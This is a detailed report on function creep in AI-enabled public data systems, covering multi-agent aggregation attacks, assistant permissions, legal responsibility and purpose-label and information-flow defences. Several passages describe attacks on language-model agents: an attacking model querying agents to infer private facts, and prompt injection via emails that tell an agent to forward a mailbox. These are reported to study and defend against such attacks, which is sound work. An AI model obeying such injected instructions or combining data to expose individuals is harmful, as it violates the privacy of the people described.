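If a city tried to avoid these problems by giving each department its own agent, someone could still question each agent in turn and combine the answers. This would be possible even if the parking office's agent saw only permits and the transport department's agent saw only video.

*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tested 119 scenarios in which each agent held one harmless-looking table, such as customer numbers with names, or customer numbers with purchases. An attacking model questioned the agents one at a time to work out something sensitive, for example that a named customer with no diagnosed heart condition was monitoring himself for one. The researchers also ran harmless requests that required combining the agents' information in the same way, to see whether a defence would block useful work.

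They compared several defences, three of which appear in the table. In each cell, the first figure is the share of sensitive attempts that failed completely and the second is the share of harmless requests that succeeded.

| Model guarding the data | Reasons about each query alone | Estimates what the questioner is trying to learn | Agents share query histories, and any one can block |
|---|---|---|---|
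| Qwen3-32B | 31.1% / 68.9% | 88.8% / 57.1% | 86.5% / 70.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% / 65.9% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 89.9% / 69.7% |
| GPT-5 | 70.5% / 63.6% | 94.2% / 61.6% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Reasoning about each query alone failed badly in two of the three models, because each query looked harmless. Sharing query histories worked much better, with little loss of useful work. But it requires the departments' agents to show one another who has been asking what, which is itself a new flow of data.

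The researchers also gave each agent a list of sensitive combinations and a record of the queries it had received. GPT-5 then blocked 92.1% of the attempts, but Qwen3-32B blocked only 29.8%, slightly fewer than with no list. Whether such a list protects people may therefore depend on the model.

The attacking model received a correct plan for each scenario, so the results are roughly the worst case. This setup is somewhat realistic for a city, since an employee who wants to misuse the data probably knows which department holds what.

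### Office assistants and inherited permissions

Workplace assistants that search an organisation's email, chats and documents can cause function creep without any new connection between databases. Such an assistant typically inherits the permissions of the employee using it, so it can open whatever that person can. These permissions are often wider than anyone intended, for example because someone shared a folder with the whole organisation to save time and then forgot about it.

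Suppose a manager in the invented city's parks department saved a spreadsheet of sickness absences in such a folder five years ago. Every employee had permission to open it, but nobody outside the team knew it existed. Now someone in another department asks the assistant why the playground repairs are late, and the answer mentions that two named gardeners are on long-term sick leave. The permissions worked as configured, but a spreadsheet kept to plan cover now lets any employee who asks the assistant find out who is sick.

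An assistant can also pass on what it finds. In *CI-Work* (2026), Fu, Qin and colleagues, mostly Microsoft researchers, tested nine models on simulated office tasks. In each task, the assistant used retrieved material to write to someone such as a manager, colleague or client. Half of the retrieved items were essential, and half were inappropriate for that reader. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed at least one inappropriate item in 15.8% of tasks, the lowest rate, and Grok-3 did so in 50.9%, the highest. DeepSeek-R1 also conveyed the smallest share of essential items, 53%.

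When users tried to help GPT-5 by listing relevant sources, which they hadn't checked for sensitive content, its leak rate almost doubled from the usual 27.8%. An instruction to withhold sensitive information lowered the usual rate to 21.3%, but it also reduced the share of essential items that GPT-5 conveyed from 93% to 81%. Larger versions of GPT-4.1 leaked more than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that small models often overlook sensitive details in long documents, so upgrading to a larger model could remove some accidental protection.

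These were older models, and newer ones may reveal less, but that doesn't fix the file permissions. Before the invented city switches on an office assistant, its IT staff could log in as a new employee with default access and ask about salaries, disciplinary cases, planned redundancies, illnesses and passwords. Whenever the assistant answers from a file that a new employee shouldn't see, someone should correct that file's permissions. Instructing the assistant not to reveal the contents would leave the file open to the next search tool.

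### Checking an agent's tools

The transport department can check its own agent before connecting it, using a procedure that needs little more than a table.

1. For each tool, write down what it takes in and what it returns, including free text and images.
2. List the joins that the agent can reach. Two tools can join if one can use the other's output, or if their outputs could describe the same person, vehicle, place or time.
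3. For each join, name the most revealing output that a curious employee with a capable model could get.
4. Treat that output as a new use and test it against the original purpose of every source involved.
5. Repeat the exercise whenever someone adds a tool, an existing tool returns something new or the model changes.

Suppose the agent is due to get five tools: the camera search, the plate reader, a lookup in the permit register, the vehicle counts and a search of residents' complaints about traffic. Five tools can form 26 combinations of two or more. The vehicle counts identify nobody, so setting them aside leaves the 11 most revealing combinations, which staff could work through in an afternoon.

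| Tools combined | What links them | Most revealing output | What the department changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera search and plate reader | The image | Every camera that a particular car passed in 30 days | The plate reader returns the number of different vans, without their plates |
| Plate reader and permit lookup | The plate | The name and address behind any photo of a car that staff upload | The permit lookup answers only "valid" or "not valid" |
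| Camera search, plate reader and permit lookup | The image, then the plate | Names of permit holders whose vans stopped near the hospital | Both changes above |
| Permit lookup and complaints search | Name and address | The car that a complainant drives | The permit lookup answers only "valid" or "not valid" |
| Camera search and complaints search | A place and time mentioned in the complaint | Pictures of the person who complained | The agent loses the complaints search |
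| All four | All of the links above | Where people who complained about the city have been driving | All three changes |

None of these outputs relates to timing signals or administering permits, so all of them would fail the purpose test. Three changes to the tools remove all six, so the department doesn't need to forbid them one by one. Engineers still get their report on which lanes vans block, and parking office staff can still look up a permit in their own system, one plate at a time.

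The link between the cameras and the complaints is the easiest to miss because the two sources have no field in common. But the agent can use a complaint such as "a lorry nearly hit me outside the school at ten past eight on Tuesday" to work out which video to fetch. The table doesn't remove every risk. The agent might still follow a distinctive car by its roof rack using the camera search alone, so the department also tests each tool with volunteers.

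If the agent can also write tickets or send messages, the department needs a second table. Hu and colleagues built one for every case in their experiment, with a row for each private fact, a column for each tool and a yes or no in each cell. A contractor repairing a barrier needs to know which one is broken, and perhaps when it broke, but not whose car hit it.

This method becomes laborious for an agent with as many tools as OS Investigate, so a reviewer would need two shortcuts. The first is to record which of a few identifying details each tool handles, such as plate, name, address, phone number, and place with time. For 45 tools and five details, that means 225 entries, and any two tools that share a detail can be joined. The second is to work backwards, as Qiao and colleagues did when they built their test cases. The reviewer starts from outputs that would do serious harm, such as a list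 of people who attend a particular mosque or visit an abortion clinic, and looks for any set of tools that could produce them. This won't find every harmful combination, but it focuses the effort on the joins that matter most.

Purpose labels on the data can make software block a forbidden join automatically, but only after somebody has identified the join.

The repeat check matters most when the new tool is open-ended. Suppose the video company's next update gives the transport department's agent web search. This one tool would connect the agent to every public website. A camera image may show a plumber's van with a business name on its side, and the agent could search for that name and find the plumber's full name, customer reviews and perhaps a home address. It could then identify the driver of a van near the hospital without using the permit register, so the department's restriction on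 the permit lookup would no longer protect that driver. The department could refuse the new tool or restrict it to a few sites that the engineers need, such as the pages that list planned roadworks.

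## Settling who answers for the new use

Suppose the invented city's transport department doesn't notice an update that gives its agent web search. A control-room employee asks who was driving the white van that stopped near the hospital, and the agent answers with a plumber's full name and home address. The employee mentions it to a friend, and soon the plumber's customers know that he is ill. The department never approved this use, the video company only added a feature, and the firm whose model linked the van to the plumber has never heard of the city.

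### What each party controls

Up to seven parties may contribute to a new use of existing data.

| Party | What it controls | What it could have prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Original collector | What to record, what to promise, how long to keep it | Any search for individuals, by storing only counts |
| Infrastructure vendor | Default settings, updates, what the logs record | Outside searches that the camera owner never agreed to |
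| AI supplier | What the model can do and refuse, and the terms of its licence | Some harmful requests, though users can split them into harmless-looking steps |
| Integrator | Which databases and tools the system connects | The join between plates and names |
| Deploying body | Whether to switch the system on, for whom and for what | Use by people with no need for it |
| Individual user | What to ask, and what to do with the answer | The particular search |
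| Legislator | Which uses are lawful, and which are crimes | Gaps that leave misuse unpunished |

One organisation often fills several roles. Flock supplies the cameras, the AI search and, with Nova, the connections to other databases. In the invented city, the transport department is both the collector and the deploying body.

Different parties can also hold controls that address the same risk. Lookout Santa Cruz, a local news site, reported that police in Capitola, California, stopped sharing license plate data with the El Cajon police, who share theirs with agencies in other states. Flock blocks searches of Capitola's data that include words such as "ICE" or "immigration".

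Legislators can control only the decisions that are brought to them. In December 2025 two San Diego council members asked the police to review the Flock contract and consider other surveillance companies, Axios reported. The police signed up for the Nova pilot that month.

The integrator's role is the easiest to leave unassigned, because connecting a tool looks like routine technical work. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) divides an AI system's authority into the data it can reach, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Ordinary access control covers only the data. Most organisations could say who let the agent read the video, but probably not who decided it could infer where somebody lives.

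### Controllers and processors

European data protection law assigns roles by what each party actually decides, whatever the contract calls them. The controller, which in the invented city is the transport department, answers for whether a use of the data is lawful. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, a processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, and must warn the controller if it thinks an instruction breaks the law.

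Under Article 28(10) of the GDPR, a processor that starts deciding the purposes and means of processing for itself becomes a controller for that processing. It then needs its own legal ground and must inform the people whose data it processes. The European Data Protection Board's guidelines let a processor choose practical details such as the software or security measures, but only the controller may decide which data to use, whose data they are, how long to process them, and who may receive them.

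In Europe, Mountain View's dispute with Flock would depend on this distinction. If Flock turned on nationwide search without permission, as the city maintains, Flock decided who could receive the data and would be a controller for those disclosures. If a city administrator turned it on, the city made that decision.

Two organisations can also be joint controllers. In the 2019 *Fashion ID* case, a German clothes shop put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, which sent visitors' data to Facebook whether or not they clicked. The EU's Court of Justice held the shop and Facebook jointly responsible for collecting and sending the data, but the shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with them afterwards. A city that switches on a vendor's feature for the benefit of both could be in the same position as the shop.

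Under Article 82, the plumber could claim compensation for all the damage from any controller or processor that bears part of the responsibility, without working out who was most at fault. That party could then recover shares from the others. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties or ignored the controller's instructions, so the plumber would do best to claim against the city.

### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

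The EU AI Act adds duties that depend on a party's role. The *provider* develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* uses it. Most of the duties concern high-risk systems, which include many of those used in policing, recruitment and border control. Before such a system goes on sale, its provider must manage its risks, document and test it, and assess whether it meets the Act's requirements.

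Article 26 gives deployers lighter obligations. They must follow the provider's instructions, check that any input data they control suits the system's intended purpose, and assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it. If they see a serious risk, they must stop using the system and report the risk. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

Article 25 transfers the provider's duties to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then no longer counts as the system's provider. It must still hand over the necessary information, unless it had clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

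Suppose the transport department had agreed to send the police a nightly list of cars with unusual routes. The Act lists software that profiles people to detect crimes as high-risk. Because the video company sold a traffic product, the department would probably become the provider and would have to test and document software that it didn't write and can't inspect. The list might also be illegal, because the Act bans predicting, from profiling alone, that a person will commit a crime.

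Smaller changes are harder to classify. Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, describes a hospital system that sorts emergency patients by priority. During an outbreak, the provider retrains it overnight for about a month, while the hospital's own engineers modify it through an interface that the provider doesn't oversee. Clinicians then find that the explanations for different patients have become too similar to be useful, but the provider insists that it is still the same system. If the hospital's changes were a substantial modification, the hospital would now be the provider.

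Ferrario proposes deciding such cases by comparing the system's intended function and documented requirements for working properly before and after the change. By that test, the hospital's system has become a new one unless its documentation already provided for the changes. Ferrario also finds that the Act has no test for whether two copies running at the same time count as the same system. A city therefore can't assume that a neighbour's assessment of the "same" search agent covers its own copy, which may have different tools.

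### Which duties apply now

Articles 25 and 26 don't bind the invented city yet. They were due to apply to the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, but EU legislators agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in service when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives a vendor some reason to install early. Existing systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change.

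The EU AI Act's bans, including the one on predicting crime solely from profiling, have applied since February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that make general-purpose models have had to give documentation to the businesses that build on them. The GDPR and the separate directive for police both apply in full. Until the end of 2027, data protection law and the contract will mostly determine who answers for a new use.

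### The purpose of a system that can do almost anything

Article 25 works only if somebody can tell when a purpose has changed. Under the Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider describes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This definition is clear enough for software that sorts emergency patients, but a video company could describe its agent as a tool to "search your video in plain language", which rules out almost no use. Providers also have a reason to advertise a system for broad use but exclude policing in the manual, because the exclusion could keep the system off the high-risk list.

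A user can change what such an agent is for by typing a sentence, without anyone modifying the software. Article 25 expressly includes general-purpose systems, but it is unclear whether one employee's request is enough to change a system's purpose or only a settled practice is. Ferrario recommends more precise, testable statements of purpose, including for generative systems. A reviewer could test a statement by trying to write a request that falls outside it, and if that is impossible, the statement does not limit how the system is used.

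A vendor's product is also evidence of the use it intends. If Flock sold OS Investigate in the EU, its 69 prepared prompts would probably be better evidence of the tool's purpose than any general description, because someone wrote each prompt for a particular kind of search.

### Many hands and the nearest operator

In 1980 the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. He would ask of each person whether they contributed to the outcome, by acting or by failing to act, and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them. Ignorance does not excuse someone who should have found out. Thompson rejected automatically blaming the person at the top, who may have had no part in the outcome, and blaming everyone in the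 organisation equally, because that lets off the few who could have stopped it.

Function creep makes this problem worse, because often nobody made the decision that people later object to. One official accepts an update, another connects a tool, and each can truthfully say that the step was small. Thompson's question about ignorance is useful here, because an official who never read the vendor's terms was still responsible for knowing what the software could do.

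Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, noticed the opposite danger that when a complex system fails, people tend to blame the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what happened. Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame, which protects the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand, which they had little practice doing at high altitude. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes.

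### The San Jose officer

In February 2025 a woman in San Jose, California, told police that the man she had accused of domestic violence seemed to know where she was. She knew that he had a cousin in the police. Investigators checked the Flock camera records and found that the cousin had looked up her car on his own phone while off duty and passed on its location. The department fired the cousin in April 2026 after an investigation of about a year, according to Carscoops' *Cop Shared Flock Data With Woman's Alleged Abuser, But Won't Face Charges* (2026). The police chief also sent the case to the state body that can end the cousin's career as an officer, ABC7's *San Jose police officer fired for allegedly sharing Flock camera data* (2026) reports.

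Prosecutors charged neither man, which the chief attributed partly to a gap in state law. California makes it a crime to misuse certain confidential police databases, but those laws don't cover plate data in the same way. Steven Clark, a former prosecutor, told ABC7 that misusing the database was not a crime because the officer was authorised to enter it.

This case was insider abuse rather than function creep, but it is a good test of both theories. Elish's theory fits poorly because the officer was in control of the machine. He chose to search for a woman and to tell the man she feared where she was, so he deserved the blame.

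Thompson's questions show that the department also bears responsibility, which firing one man doesn't address. After the case, the department stopped officers from using the system on personal devices and began testing software that flags suspicious searches. In a city with nearly 500 Flock cameras, it could have banned personal phones from the start. The search log held the evidence all along, but investigators opened it only because the woman complained. The department contributed by omission, and ignorance would be a weak excuse because officers elsewhere had already misused plate readers in the same way.

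The legislature's share is harder to judge, because the gap in the law is only partial. Ban the Cams' *Ex-Costa Mesa police officer accused of using Flock cameras* (2026), a post on a campaign site, reports that another California officer pleaded guilty to misdemeanours including unauthorised computer access. He had used Flock to track his mistress and romantic rivals, but he had also used the state's police database, which may be why prosecutors could bring the computer access charge. Prosecutors in other states have also brought charges. The Marshall Project (2026) describes a former Milwaukee officer who pleaded not guilty to attempted misconduct in public office over plate searches. The Institute for Justice lists three officers whom Georgia prosecutors charged in September 2026 alone.

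San Jose's mayor and vice mayor want the state to add criminal penalties for misusing Flock data, according to KQED's *It's Not Illegal for California Police to Misuse Flock Data*. In Britain, the offence depends on how someone uses the data rather than whether they had access to the database. The Data Protection Act 2018 makes it a crime to knowingly obtain or disclose personal data without the controller's consent, so an officer's valid password would be no defence.

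### General Motors' driving data

Unlike the San Jose officer, who broke his employer's rules, General Motors made the new use a line of business. In March 2024 Kashmir Hill of the New York Times described a man near Seattle whose car insurance had gone up by 21% in 2022. When he asked the data broker LexisNexis for his file, it listed 640 trips in his Chevrolet over six months, with the times, the distance, and any speeding or hard braking. GM had collected the data through the car's internet connection and a feature called Smart Driver, which it presented to customers as a way to improve their driving.

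The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against GM and its subsidiary OnStar in January 2025. It alleged that GM had enrolled customers through a misleading process and had collected their precise location as often as every three seconds. GM then sold driving data to consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set prices or refuse cover. GM had already ended the programme, soon after Hill's article.

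The FTC's order against GM became final in January 2026. For five years GM may not give location or driving-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For 20 years it must, with some exceptions, get drivers' express consent before it collects or shares data from their cars, and it must let them obtain and delete those data. The FTC imposed no fine.

At least four parties contributed to that 21% increase: the carmaker, the broker, the insurer and the dealer's staff who sold the car. The FTC acted against GM, the original collector. That seems the right choice, because only GM had made promises to the drivers, and without its data the brokers would have had no trips to sell. But the order against GM does not bind the brokers or insurers that already had the records, and drivers who had paid more got nothing back from it.

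### Whether an AI supplier can limit later uses

An AI supplier might try to rule out a use in advance through its terms, as Anthropic did with the US Department of Defense, which now uses the name Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The usage policy for the department's versions of Anthropic's model, Claude, allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The court called the policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technically or directly see how the department used the model. A monitor in the government version scored prompts for risk, but it could not block them, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

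In autumn 2025 the department asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In defending the one on surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. The German constitutional court reasoned similarly that old safeguards assumed slow human analysts. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, replied that other suppliers had raised no such concerns and that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department.

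Anthropic refused the new term on 26 February 2026. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and the department designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes. This sent the dispute to two courts, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

On 27 August the California court set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. It noted that the department could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic.

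On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, quotes the opinion at length. Under the broader statute, a supply-chain risk includes the risk that someone will manipulate a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that motive is irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had no remote off-switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the majority thought that was enough to meet the definition. They found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulation.

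The government's side has a serious argument about responsibility, which is that voters can remove a government and courts can review what it does, but neither has much say over a software company's terms. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the government, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vendor of critical AI reserves control over lawful uses. On this view, if the law on surveillance is out of date, Congress should change it.

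Anthropic's supporters can answer that the company was refusing to sell a service, not running the military. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the statute covered sabotage and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label. Anthropic made a similar argument when it asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

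The majority's worry about unpredictable models is also hard to limit to one company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that one of the judges at the hearing in May called the technology a "fundamental black box". In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other such model. Anthropic differed in its terms and in whether the department trusted it.

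The rehearing request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

As reported, neither ruling invalidates a contract term that bans mass surveillance. A supplier can refuse to sell, and it can make a customer argue openly for a use that the customer might otherwise have adopted quietly, which gives some protection against function creep. But Anthropic had to rely on its customer's word, and the customer could turn to other suppliers. The majority's reasoning suggests that building the limit into the model could also count as manipulation, at least in federal national-security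 purchasing. A city should therefore treat its AI supplier's terms as an extra safeguard and take responsibility for how it uses the system.

### Named owners in the invented city

The transport department draws up a register with one owner for each decision. The city's copy lists a person's name and a deputy beside each job title.

| Decision | Who answers for it | What that person can refuse or stop |
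|---|---|---|
| What the cameras record, and for how long the city keeps it | Head of transport | Any recording that signal timing doesn't need |
| Whether a new use fits "signal timing" | Deputy head of transport, after written advice from the data protection officer | The new use |
| Which tools the agent can call | Lead systems engineer | Any new connection |
| Whether the agent may look up permits | Head of the parking office | The lookup, at any time |
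| Whether to accept a software update | Contract manager | The update, until the volunteer tests have passed |
| Who has an account, and on which devices | Control-room manager | Any account, on the same day |
| What to search for, and whom to tell | The employee who runs the search | The search, even if a manager asks for it |
| Whether the police get video | Disclosure officer | Any request without a legal basis |
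| What the police do with the video | The inspector who signed the request | Any use beyond the case on the request |
| Whether the video company uses footage for itself | The company's data protection lead | Any use the city hasn't instructed |

The last column is a check for what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If nobody can fill in a cell in that column, the person in that row would take the blame for something they had no power to stop, and the city should move the decision to someone who has that power.

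The data protection officer shouldn't own the second row, because the GDPR doesn't let that officer take on tasks that create a conflict of interest, and an officer who approved new uses would have to check their own decisions. The officer's written advice goes in the register, so anyone can see when a manager has overruled it.

The parking office decides who can use the permit lookup because it collected the addresses and promised to use them only for permits. If the transport department made that decision, the people who wanted the names would also approve access to them.

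In the plumber's case, the contract manager would answer for accepting the update untested, and the employee for telling a friend. The city, as data controller, would still owe the plumber compensation, regardless of which individuals its register lists as responsible. The video company's responsibility depends largely on whether it had agreed to announce new functions, so the contract manager needs to negotiate that promise before the agent goes live.

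## Building purpose and provenance checks into software

In the invented city, the head of the parking office can refuse to let the agent look up permits, but only if someone asks. An agent may call its tools dozens of times to answer one request, too fast for any official to review the calls. Software can check each call as it happens if it has a record of what each piece of data is for, where it came from, and which restrictions a result inherits from the data used to produce it.

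### Databases that check the purpose of a query

Ordinary access control checks only who is asking, so a clerk who may read the permit register can open it to renew a permit or to find out where a neighbour's ex-husband lives. In 2002 Rakesh Agrawal and colleagues at IBM proposed a "Hippocratic database", named after the doctors' oath, which promises confidentiality. It would keep a table stating, for each purpose, which fields staff could read, who else could receive them and how long the organisation could store them. Every query would include a purpose, and the database would run it only if the table allowed that purpose. It would also compare each query with the usual pattern for its purpose, which might catch a clerk who claimed to be renewing one permit while reading thousands of addresses.

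Other researchers worked out how to build parts of that design. Kristen LeFevre and colleagues showed in 2004 that software could rewrite each query so that forbidden cells came back blank. In 2005 Ji-Won Byun, Elisa Bertino and Ninghui Li set out *purpose-based access control*, which arranges purposes in a tree, so that permission for "parking administration" would cover "permit renewal" and anything else beneath it. Data can carry both allowed and prohibited purposes, and prohibitions take precedence. Users state their purpose, and the system checks whether their role entitles them to it.

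*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) mentions Data Guard, a recent system that masks fields in data warehouses according to purpose. But Data Guard checks the purpose only when data leave the database. If a clerk exports the permitted rows to a spreadsheet, nothing in the spreadsheet records what the rows were for.

### Recording where data came from

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web, published PROV, a common vocabulary for provenance. It describes entities (such as a table or an image), activities that use entities and produce new ones, and the "agents" responsible, which can be people, organisations or programs. A PROV record for the invented city's lane report would show that an activity called "lane analysis, 3 March" produced the report using video from camera 212, and that the video company's software carried out the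 analysis on behalf of the transport department.

An auditor can use these records to trace the report back to the camera, and an engineer can use them to find every report, table and model that contains the camera's data. The city would need to know where that data went if it ever withdrew permission for the camera.

Companies usually call a map of such movements data lineage. Engineers can build one by analysing code, logging reads and writes, or examining queries after they run, as Meta (2024) explains in an engineering post. For AI agents, Darapaneni and colleagues propose extending lineage to record the source data, the agent's inference, decision and action, and the action's effect, with an entry whenever one agent hands work to another. Such a record would have shown how the plumber's name reached the control room.

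PROV, the W3C standard for recording where data came from, has no term for permitted uses, though its users can add one. *Data Flow Control* (2026) argues that existing provenance systems serve audits and later analysis, and proposes that databases check rules about data flows while a query runs. One such rule might forbid an agent serving one customer from using another customer's data. The proposal covers a single query at a time, so an agent could still run two permitted queries and combine the results.

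### Labels that travel with data

The computer scientist Dorothy Denning described a more general solution, *information-flow control*, in 1976. Each piece of data carries a label, and whatever a program computes from labelled data gets a label at least as strict as those of its inputs. The clerk's spreadsheet would carry the same restrictions as the register if the spreadsheet program supported the labels.

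When labels list permitted purposes, combined data may be used only for purposes that every input allows. If P(x) is the set of purposes allowed for data x, then a join of x and y may be used only for the purposes in P(x) ∩ P(y), those found in both sets.

| Data | Allowed purposes |
|---|---|
| Plate reads | signal timing, stolen vehicles |
| Dispatch records of emergency calls | emergency response, stolen vehicles |
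| Billing addresses | billing |
| Plate reads joined with dispatch records | stolen vehicles |
| All three joined | none |

A detective looking for a stolen car could match plate reads with emergency calls, because "stolen vehicles" is on both lists. Adding the billing addresses leaves no purpose common to all three datasets, so the software refuses the query, whoever sends it and whatever reason they give. The order and timing of the joins make no difference. If the detective saved the first result as "March incidents" and a colleague tried to match it with billing addresses a year later, the table would still carry the label "stolen vehicles" and the software would still refuse the query.

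A join that passes the check may still be a bad idea. Matching plate reads with dispatch records could show which drivers were near each emergency in the city, and the people who wrote the two lists may never have considered that. Germany's constitutional court treated automated linking as an intrusion in its own right for much the same reason. The rule only detects joins that a label forbids, so somebody still has to judge the rest.

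Intersecting permitted uses can remove uses but never add them, so results can become less usable at each step. The city couldn't publish the hourly count of vans in each lane, because the count would inherit every restriction on the video even though it identifies nobody. Systems therefore need an approved way to loosen a label. *Picachv* (2025) lists the operations that can loosen the label on each cell of a table. The invented city might approve "count vehicles by lane and hour, and suppress any count below ten".

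### Meta's Policy Zones

Meta has the largest documented deployment of purpose labels, and it had a strong reason to build one. In a 2019 settlement with the FTC, it agreed to pay a $5 billion fine and overhaul its privacy programme. Two years later, Facebook's privacy engineers were still warning, in a document that was later leaked, that they could not adequately control how its systems used data. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2022), in *Facebook Doesn’t Know What It Does With Your Data*, quoted from the document, in which the engineers compare user data to ink poured into a lake. According to Information Age's *Facebook has lost control of your data*, they wrote that Facebook couldn't confidently make commitments such as "we will not use X data for Y purpose". IAPP's *Leaked document suggests difficulty of controlling collected user data* reports that a spokesperson called it "simply inaccurate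 to conclude" that the company could not comply with privacy rules.

Policy Zones is Meta's system for enforcing commitments of that kind. Meta (2025) illustrates it with data about messages, such as delivery times, that excludes their content. The code that first records the data labels it MESSAGING_DATA, and a central configuration lists the purposes for which staff and programs may use data with that label. If an engineer writes a daily job that counts how many messages each user sent, software identifies the tables its query reads and writes, then checks their labels and the job's purpose. If the output table lacks the messaging label, the software stops the job and suggests a fix.

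The label also applies to what AI training produces from the data. A spam filter trained on messaging data gets the messaging label, as do the intermediate tables that the training job writes. This is close to the purpose limit on trained models that Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose, but the labeling applies only within one company.

To introduce a restriction, Meta's engineers find where the company collects the data, trace where it goes, and deal with each flow that would break the rule. They can label the destination, block the flow, or record that the restricted data never reaches the destination. Until they finish, Policy Zones can log violations without blocking them. Old systems often depend on forgotten flows, so blocking everything at once would break products.

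By July 2025 the system controlled access to millions of datasets in Meta's data warehouse and analysed tens of millions of data flows a day. Meta says in its *Privacy progress update* that Policy Zones apply across its infrastructure, and it has extended its tracking and policy checks to generative AI (InfoQ, 2026). In 2025, however, the software still could not follow some custom code, so in those places Meta went back to physically separating data kept for different purposes.

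Meta has spent more than $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019, and over 3,000 employees support it, according to *Reflecting on Meta’s $8 Billion Investment in Privacy* (Protti, 2025). That figure covers much more than Policy Zones. Connecting Policy Zones to Meta's major systems took years, and a single complex restriction can require work from hundreds or thousands of engineers.

In *Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones*, Marsala (2025) lists three early designs that Meta had to rethink: spreading policies automatically from service to service, using one policy for every privacy requirement, and checking all access to data stores at a single point. Meta also started with a language that could express very detailed rules, but its engineers struggled to understand why the system had blocked them. Meta therefore switched to simple labels and moved the exceptions into a separate process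 for relabelling data. In *Policy Zones*, Waye (2025), another Meta engineer, still counted relabelling among the main challenges.

All of these figures come from Meta. The FTC settlement provides for an independent assessor of the privacy programme, but the company's engineering posts don't include counts of the forbidden uses that Policy Zones stopped or missed, or of the labels that staff removed. The posts are good evidence that label checks can run at enormous scale, but weak evidence of how much function creep the checks prevent. Meta also writes the list of allowed purposes, so if it added "advertising" to the list for messaging data, the software would allow that use.

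### Labels for AI agents

Policy Zones can inspect a database query before it runs. A language model is harder to control because it mixes all its input together, and nobody can tell exactly which input affected which word of the output. Researchers who give agents labels therefore tend either to assume that every input affected the answer or to keep restricted data away from the model.

Researchers who built provenance checks into AI agents were mostly trying to solve a security problem called prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent will read. An email might contain a line telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox, and the agent might obey. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, separates planning from reading. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a program tracks which values depend on which others and checks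 the rules at each tool call. Each value has a label that records its sources and who may read it, according to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026).

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), takes a similar approach. It gives every piece of data one label for whether an outsider could have tampered with it and another for who may read it. Reader lists combine in the same way as purposes. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

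When a tool returns data that would tighten the restrictions on the agent, FIDES stores the data outside the main model's context and gives the model a placeholder. The main model can pass the placeholder to another tool, or ask a second model, which has no tools, to read the hidden data and answer a question. The system can restrict that answer to yes or no.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on 97 tasks in four simulated settings, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Hidden instructions succeeded 152 times against an agent without checks, and never when the checks were on. The next table shows the share of tasks that agents completed without attacks.

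| Setting | Plain agent, no checks | Plain agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

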